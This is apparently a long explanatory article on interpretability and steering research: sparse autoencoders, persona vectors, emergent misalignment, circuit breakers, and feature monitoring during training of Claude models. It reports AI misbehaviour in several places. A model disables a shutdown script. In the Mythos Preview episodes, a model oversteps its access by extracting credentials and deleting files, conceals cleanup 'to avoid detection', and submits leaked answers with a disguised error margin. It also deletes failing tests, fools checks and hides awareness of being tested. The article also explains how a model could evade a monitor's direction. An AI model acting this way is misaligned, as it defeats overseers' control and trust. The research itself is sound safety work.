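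The number of active features is still a practical problem. If 50 features are active on each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 feature activations to read, and many of them concern punctuation or grammar. In June 2026, Anthropic described an SAE that takes the average activation over a whole message from the user or the model, so the same reply would produce only 50 feature activations.

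Anthropic's researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. In one conversation, the model wrongly said 95 was the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's most active feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

A language model judged that averaged features described a turn more completely than ordinary ones 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging removes specific words and phrases, so an auditor could use the averaged features to find suspicious conversations and the ordinary ones to examine them.

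Developers have found some practical uses for SAEs. OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature linked to broad misbehaviour, and Anthropic has used SAEs to monitor Claude's training. In these cases, researchers use the features to decide what to investigate and can check the resulting explanation in other ways. If they already know which concept they want to detect or steer, the evidence favours starting with a linear probe or a prompt.

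### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which had already reduced its work on SAEs, gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, whether or not these use the model's internals.

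The team spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before SAEs became useful. The tests on harmful prompts showed more clearly whether they were useful. If the team had run such tests earlier, it might have changed direction before putting so much work into SAEs.

In one investigation that illustrates the new approach, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied. They didn't need SAEs or any other access to the model's internals.

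The team also changed what it expects to prove with interpretability. It considers these methods good at suggesting what drives a behaviour but weak at explaining it completely or precisely. It therefore prefers to investigate particular incidents, such as whether a model introduced a security flaw deliberately or by mistake, rather than try to prove that a model is safe in every situation. An incomplete explanation can be enough to settle whether a flaw was deliberate, whereas proving safety would require ruling out every hidden mechanism.

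### Critics who still want complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail. Without that understanding, a fix may unexpectedly stop working on a new kind of model. Gao compares relying on such fixes to repairing software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

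Gao also argues that research on complete understanding has clear measures of progress. Researchers can test whether a circuit works alone, as with the weight-sparse models. They can also replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and check whether the model still performs as well. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. As a next step, Gao proposes building a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small model from 2018.

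One commenter on Gao's post doubted that complete understanding of a large model is possible even in principle, because the model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model, and self-repair makes even approximate arguments difficult. Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods are also limited, because training a model against a probe's signal may teach it to hide what the probe detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

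The disagreement is partly about how soon the most dangerous systems will arrive. Research on small, readable models could prove useful if those systems are many years away, or if AI can do most of the research. If they arrive within a year or two, methods that already work on large models are more likely to help. Gao's argument also doesn't justify SAEs in their current form, since their large reconstruction errors are a problem for complete understanding too.

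*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a third approach, training AI assistants to explain other models. An assistant learns to predict a model's behaviour from that model's activations, then answers people's questions about the model. In one design, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers using only that list. The post justifies using sparse features on the grounds that people can inspect them, and does not assume that they are the model's true units of thought.

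Such assistants could benefit from more computation, but their explanations may be no easier to verify. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes this criticism of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which also turn activations into text. Researchers can't trace an explanation back to a particular part of the activation, and the network that writes it may add information the activation doesn't contain.

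## Can steering prevent a model from learning or showing bad traits?

OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to show one narrow fault starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in February 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The tuned model wrote insecure code, but its answers to questions unrelated to code also included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and a stated wish to take over the world.

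The insecure code alone doesn't seem to explain this. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

The effect is also less common than early reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original misalignment rate of about 20% came from eight questions selected after the fact, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only the two largest instruction-following models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Training on bad advice affects smaller models more than training on insecure code does. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that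 a Qwen model with 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, but 20% to 26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

### Finding the toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They then measured each feature's activity while the model answered 44 test questions, before and after they trained it on bad advice. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and picked the ten that most increased misbehaviour. Steering the misaligned versions away from these features reduced their misbehaviour.

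The most influential feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Kaczér and colleagues report that steering against features of this kind reduced misalignment by around 85%. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

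Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening a villain character makes the new training examples easier to predict. Villains also behave badly in other ways, so training on bad advice about car repairs changes the model's other behaviour too. Some reasoning models that OpenAI trained on bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

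In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

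The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones in different proportions. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions at that level. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

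The researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, which made the feature easier to find. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer could read 100 feature descriptions, but would need some idea of the misbehaviour to test which features mattered.

### Misbehaviour that survives retraining

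Ordinary training reversed most of the misalignment. Training GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. A developer who discovers the problem can therefore fix much of it without using the model's internals.

However, some of the misbehaviour can remain hidden. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

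Mixing good and bad examples in the same training run hid much more misalignment. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 25% of the time with the coding prompt. With only 5% insecure code, the coding prompt still brought out some misalignment. The toxic persona feature gave its warning at the same 5% level, so it may have detected a real problem that the standard questions missed.

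### How to build and use a persona vector

In July 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues published a way to find the direction for a trait without a sparse autoencoder. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. To find a direction for "evil", a researcher tells the model to be evil and asks it questions that invite evil answers, then repeats the process with instructions to be good. Another language model checks the answers and discards any that don't fit the instructions. The researcher then averages the model's activations over all the words in each set of answers and subtracts the good average from the evil one, much as for the refusal direction.

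The result is called a persona vector. Kaczér and colleagues could compute one for a model with 7 or 32 billion weights in under an hour on a single GPU.

A developer can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this to a model's usual character. They collected activations while three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They then subtracted the average over these roles from the average for the model's normal answers, which gave a direction for behaving like an assistant. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, the activations of a Llama model with 70 billion weights moved steadily away from the assistant end of this direction, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

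To prevent this, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move. If r is the assistant direction, rescaled to length one, and τ is the lowest normal projection, the rule can be written as

x′ = x + (τ − x · r) r if x · r is below τ, and x otherwise

With τ at 4, an activation with a projection of 5 onto r stays the same, while one with a projection of 1 has 3 added along r. This activation capping leaves normal answers mostly unchanged, whereas ordinary steering changes every answer. It made harmful and bizarre replies less frequent without reducing the models' abilities, and it made role-play jailbreaks less effective.

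### Adding the bad trait during training

A developer can also subtract a persona vector from a finished model's activations to suppress the trait. But the trait is still in the weights, so the subtraction has to continue for as long as the model is in use. Chen, Arditi and colleagues therefore proposed preventative steering, in which the developer adds the vector for the bad trait during training and stops adding it afterwards.

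A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the model's projection on the evil direction starts at 0, and a projection of 5 would best predict the bad training examples. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce a projection of 5. If the developer adds the 5 with a steering vector during training, training no longer pushes the weights in that direction. If the developer adds 7, training pushes the weights' contribution towards −2. Once the developer removes the vector, the model's projection is 0 or −2 instead of 5.

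Grant and colleagues observed such a reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on evil answers pushed the activations further along the evil direction without the vector, but pushed them back with it. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. The reversal only partly explains why the method works, because some protection remained when the researchers removed the reversal from the training signal.

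They scored how evil the model's answers were from 0 to 100. After training on strongly evil data, the model scored 92 without the vector and 33 with it. On milder data, the vector reduced the score from 34 to 1. When a model that was already evil trained on more evil data, its score ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

### What else the model fails to learn

Protection can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil training answers in capital letters, so that each example taught a harmless habit along with the harmful one. The model's new answers were 99% capitals without protection and 51% with the vector. Stronger steering nearly eliminated the evil answers but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

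Steering during training seems to do less harm than steering afterwards. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. The model's accuracy on these facts rose from 6% to 93%, but learning new facts can make a model more likely to make up false ones. The researchers set each kind of steering to the strength needed to bring made-up answers back to their original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with steering during training and 37% with steering afterwards. Steering afterwards also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, the exam-style test, while steering during training barely changed it.

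Checking only a steered model's general ability can miss changes in how it responds to harmful requests. A single direction largely governs refusal in many models, so a persona vector that overlaps with it can change these responses. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.1 points in any series of tests, but refusals changed considerably.

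Steering against hallucination reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 91% to 6% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the model's hallucination score stayed at 70 out of 100. The hallucination training data had itself weakened refusals, so the steering vector may mainly have prevented that damage. Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test but fell slightly on another. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one test. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

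Tang and colleagues also suppressed the target traits less than Chen and Arditi did. They steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all layers, which may explain part of the difference.

Preventative steering had a more basic problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. It kept the model from improving at its task. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on maths problems, and ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they added an "evil" vector during training, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength. The vector probably worsened the attempts the model was supposed to learn from. This is a serious limitation, because developers now use reinforcement learning for much of a model's later training.

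### Removing the concept instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues published in July 2025, takes the opposite approach and ablates the unwanted directions, but only during training. Changes along those directions then don't affect the model's predictions, so strengthening the concept there doesn't lower the training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion weights. In their view, its main drawback is that people have to interpret sparse autoencoder features for each new model.

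Concept ablation did less well in a wider comparison. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used nine tests, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, in which the training data taught a useful trait and a harmful one together. In one test, the model was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and had to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering gave a better balance between learning the useful trait and avoiding the harmful one than concept ablation did.

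Riché and colleagues' own method did even better, though the differences between the best methods were small compared with the uncertainty in the results. They first trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to produce the harmful trait. They attached it while the model learned the new task, then discarded it. This follows the same logic as preventative steering, but an adapter can represent more complicated behaviour than a single vector.

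### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, representation rerouting, that permanently changes the activations behind harmful answers. Despite the name "circuit breakers", the method doesn't require tracing a circuit.

The researchers collected examples of harmful answers and of ordinary conversation. They then trained a copy of the model with two goals, where x is an activation in the original model and x′ the corresponding one in the copy:

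harmful loss = max(0, cosine similarity of x and x′)

ordinary loss = |x − x′|

The harmful loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, so the model can no longer use the old activation to continue the answer. The ordinary loss keeps everything else the same. Training starts with all the emphasis on the harmful examples and gradually shifts some to the ordinary ones.

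Zou and colleagues compared the result with the original models and, for Mistral, with a version other researchers had trained against particular attacks. The table shows the average success rate over ten tests, nine of which used attacks, and a conversational quality score out of 10.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 |
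| Mistral-7B, trained against attacks | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 3.8% | 8.00 |

Rerouting worked against attacks the researchers had not used in training, and it adds no computation when the model runs. The weakest result was on Mistral, where an attack that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the request still succeeded 23% of the time.

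### Can changed prompts or better data do the same job?

Inoculation prompting works on the same principle as preventative steering but uses a prompt instead of a vector. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removes it after training. Riché and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's production reinforcement learning. In Grant and colleagues' test on evil answers, prompts protected the model about as well as the vector did but did much less to remove a trait the model already had.

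Kaczér and colleagues compared both methods with adding safe examples to the training data, which increased its size by only 5%. They chose examples whose answers were assigned a much higher probability by an aligned model than by misaligned models. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to general questions.

| Training data | No protection | Persona vector | Inoculation prompt | Selected safe examples |
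|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 0.8% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.9% | 1.3% |

The persona vector reduced misalignment by 97% on average and the selected examples by 94%. Prompts were much less effective on this model but worked on a version with 32 billion weights. The selected examples interfered less with what the model learned from the training data, and they should be easier to use in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues found that even randomly chosen safe examples did not reduce the model's progress in maths.

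For GPT-4.1, another kind of added data may work better. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), adding a model's reports about itself gave more protection than ordinary safe examples or an inoculation prompt. At the highest proportion tested, these reports increased the training data by half.

Stopping training early can also help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping before it appeared preserved at least 90% of the new skill. This worked on a model with 671 billion weights, far larger than those in most steering tests. They could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they instead trained it at 3% of the usual learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance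 on the task.

These simpler methods can leave hidden misbehaviour as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to claim to be Hitler, and added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models never or almost never made the claim without a system prompt, but made it nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the behaviour back in some models.

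Activations could help developers find such triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour if it produces activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted the strongest triggers better than similarity between the texts. A developer could use this measure to choose which prompts to test before releasing a model.

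### When steering pushes the wrong way

Steering can improve a model's behavior on average and still make it worse on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that in many of their datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports an overall share of 29% to 43%, depending on the wording of the prompts used to build the vector.

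Averaging partly explains this. Suppose three pairs of contrasting prompts produce activation differences of (2, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is (1, 0), so steering with it moves inputs like the third pair the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 behaviours on a Llama model with 7 billion weights and found that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. Developers can check how similar the directions are before they steer a model. Steering more strongly is not a good way to overcome weak results, because it can make the text worse.

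A large steering effect can also be misleading. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested steering on misaligned models from four families. Using a direction from the same model reduced Llama's misaligned answers from 83 to 32 out of 115. A direction taken from Qwen seemed to work almost as well, reducing them from 79 to 33, but random directions produced at least half of that reduction. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from simply disturbing the model. Developers will probably need to compute a new direction for each model.

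Steering can also lose its advantage over prompting when a new model follows instructions better. Kurzeja and a co-author trained steering vectors to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful, the same goal as the earlier work on shifting attention heads. The vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% in the first version of the model. Prompts worked much better in the second version, and the vectors no longer outperformed them, so the researchers ended the project.

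## What has reading internals changed in the testing and training of frontier models?

Developers have used steering in safety tests to study how a model would behave if it did not recognise the test. Steering can weaken the model's internal signs of recognition without changing the text it reads. Prompts can't easily achieve the same effect, because a prompt insisting that the situation is real may make the model more likely to treat it as a test.

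### Suppressing awareness of a test

Anthropic needed to read the model's internals before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), drawing on the company's report, reports that the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, compared with about 11% for its predecessor. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, it also wrote that it suspected a test.

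Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some through simple contrasts, such as calling a scenario fictional or calling it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions the harmful actions returned. The rate of harmful actions was between 0% and 5% in most settings and reached 8% to 9% at worst. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the disturbance from steering alone doesn't explain the change.

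Google DeepMind concludes from this that Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately picked the most ethical action to pass, so the tests had been measuring awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Misbehaviour would rise as awareness falls under either explanation, so the steering experiment can't show which is right. Either way, the original score of zero was too optimistic. But the 8% isn't an estimate of misbehaviour in real use, because it comes from the most affected settings and from a model with altered activations.

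Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, describes a similar test with closer controls. The researchers built three directions from pairs of prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that behave the same. They built the control directions the same way from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

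At the middle layer, the intervention was roughly

x′ = x − 0.1v

where v is as long as an average activation there. If a typical activation has a length of 100, the researchers subtracted a vector of length 10. Stronger steering began to produce incoherent replies.

Suppressing awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, this early version of Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The experiment gave Anthropic a better reason to trust its tests but didn't make the model safer.

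### Watching features while a model trains

Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's activations during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used one sparse autoencoder, trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated system picked out features for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). The researchers added features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

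They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the text:

transcript score = maxₜ z(t)

where z(t) is the feature's activation at token t. They flagged the transcript if its score reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

This threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. With 50 independent features, it would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts for at least one feature. Anthropic therefore had Claude group the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as a story about a deceitful character. Claude filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst groups.

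In one flagged episode, the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored, and found some. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another episode, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but couldn't finish the task with the tools it had. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly, while features for snooping and bypassing security were active.

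A third episode exposed a fault in the training setup. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active while it considered this. The solution worked, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a model for something it represented as wrong might affect its other behaviour, as in emergent misalignment.

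Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way. Its account doesn't measure how much the fixes reduced misbehaviour, or how many of the same problems a reviewer with only the transcripts would have noticed. In all three episodes the suspicious actions were visible in the text. The features helped Anthropic decide which of a very large number of transcripts people should read.

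### Why the monitor stayed out of the training signal

Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Suppose a developer did, by adding a monitor's reading to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = task loss + λ(w · x)

Here w is the monitor's direction and λ sets how much its reading counts. The model can lower the second term either by no longer cheating or by representing the cheating somewhere else.

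For example, let w be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that cheating produces the activation (3, 1), which gives a reading of 2.6. If training moves the activation to (2.4, −1.8), the reading falls to zero. The activation is nearly as long as before, and later layers can learn to use it in its new position. Because cheating still earns the task reward, training may well favour this change, and the developer would then see a reading of zero from a model that cheats. Henry cites Bailey and colleagues, who reduced the share of cases that a probe caught to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the training.

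Repairing a faulty task after the monitor flags it puts much less pressure on the monitor, because training receives no information about how to lower the reading. Some pressure remains, since a developer who tried one training setup after another until the flags disappeared would be selecting for models that the monitor can't read. Keeping a separate monitor that nobody consults until the end would help.

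This argument applies less directly to preventative steering, which also uses a direction during training but adds a fixed vector instead of rewarding the model for a low reading. A model can also learn to hide things from a monitor that reads its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to monitor its agents without giving them an incentive to obscure or evade.

### What comes before a destructive action

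An earlier version of Mythos Preview sometimes took irreversible actions in coding sessions without permission. For example, it deleted files the user hadn't mentioned, or changed a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. To study this, Anthropic took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue them many times with different steering vectors.

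| Steered towards | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful or relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration or paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as cautious or analytical | More | Fewer |

The researchers had expected some of these results, but not that calm would make the model more destructive. They suspect that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which makes the risks more prominent. Activations in unsteered sessions fitted the same pattern. On average, positive emotions were more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think, while negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

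The correlation and the intervention point to the same cause, which is fairly strong evidence for it. The obvious remedy, though, is to instruct or train the model to deliberate before any irreversible step, which doesn't require steering. Anthropic reports that these behaviours became much rarer and less severe in the final version, but it doesn't attribute the improvement to the steering experiments.

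Features for the misbehaviour itself were harder to use. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers steered away from that feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and continued by ordinary means, but steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused.

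In some other cases, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the misbehaviour, and only stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the forbidden action and its badness. A developer who turned the feature down because of its label would remove part of what makes the model refuse. The effects of individual features also changed during post-training, so a developer would have to measure them again after each stage.

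Anthropic's researchers had difficulty tracing changes in behaviour during post-training to particular internal representations. They sometimes did better with a plain text search of the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the misbehaviour, which turned up examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

### Turning activations into text and back

The monitoring depends on features that someone has labelled, and it can miss whatever the dictionary lacks. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce a written description instead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the procedure, which uses three copies of a model. The first stays as it is and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, learns to turn an activation into text. The third, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the original numbers:

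x → written explanation → x̂

loss = |x − x̂|²

An explanation scores well if the reconstruction x̂ is close to x. Suppose the activation comes from a point where the model is about to write "rabbit" to complete a rhyme. The explanation "a poem about an animal" would fit many activations, so mentioning the planned rhyme should allow a closer reconstruction. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by rewarding explanations that the reconstructor can use.

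Training the two networks requires no labels for what an activation means. The score doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three models they tested, the largest being Claude Opus 4.6.

The explanations sometimes include made-up details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. A researcher can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a made-up claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over many tokens and try to confirm them with another method.

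The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every activation at one layer in a 100,000-token session would take 30 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. In the Mythos Preview tests, its researchers read the activation at the token just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write next.

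Activation oracles are the supervised version of the idea. Anthropic described them in December 2025 as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. The training requires questions with known answers, but the auditor can then ask about something specific. An NLA needs no such answers, but its description may leave out what the auditor wanted to know. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic called its unsupervised method an activation oracle too. It later renamed that method an activation verbalizer to distinguish it from the supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues had introduced.

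### Finding causes and hidden motives

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. NLA explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible, which the company could then correct.

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could uncover a model's hidden motivation without access to the training data that had caused it. It repeated its earlier auditing game with automated auditors instead of human teams, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. The auditors with NLAs found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

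This addresses a weakness of the earlier game, where the successful teams could search the training data. But the best auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would find the motive at least once about 75% of the time. The developer would then have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Researchers had deliberately trained this motive into the model, and one that arose by itself might be harder or easier to find.

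After a model misbehaves, the explanations can help to distinguish an accident from concealment. An early version of Mythos Preview once wrote code that would run with permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and the code removed itself afterwards. The model added a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a plausible reason. But features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands, and the verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

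In another episode, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task. The model wrote an overly broad search that displayed the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that it exposed the answer by accident, but features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure without disclosing where it came from, and widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

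The model had written part of this plan in its reasoning, so the transcript alone showed the concealment. The internals mainly added evidence about the original search. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the absence of an active feature may mean only that the sparse autoencoder's dictionary is incomplete. When the model deleted a test file that its change had broken and reported success, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grader awareness. Anthropic trusted the descriptions in this case and suspected that the dictionary was too small.

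The model also used macros in a task that prohibited them, then set an unused variable to declare that it had used none. The explanations described this as a trick to fool an automatic check, although the model's written output contained no reasoning about grading. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning caused the trick. In the final version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had not seen cover-ups like those in the first two episodes, but it doesn't attribute the improvement to any of these methods.

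### How often does a model recognise a test?

NLAs suggest that Claude suspects a test more often than its written reasoning shows. In one test of whether it would do something destructive while coding, the NLA explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on, it was less than 1%.

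The low figure for real conversations is an important control, because a verbalizer that routinely invented suspicions should have invented them there too. Mythos Preview showed a similar contrast. In its simulated safety audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of a test, most of it unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside Anthropic, the rate was 0.3%. But ordinary coding is less dramatic than most audit scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that false suspicions could be more common in real high-stakes situations.

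A probe built from prompts that did and didn't describe a test was noisy, and it agreed only weakly with the verbalizer on individual cases. The rates are therefore rough. They support the claim that models recognise many tests without saying so, but a small difference between two models might be due to the tools.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed evaluation awareness linked to a particular choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. The percentages are the shares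 of transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a particular choice.

The 43% isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 7.6%, which is a percentage of turns. A transcript has many turns, and most full audit transcripts of Mythos Preview also contained some silent awareness. The new score also requires the awareness to be linked to a choice, which the older one did not.

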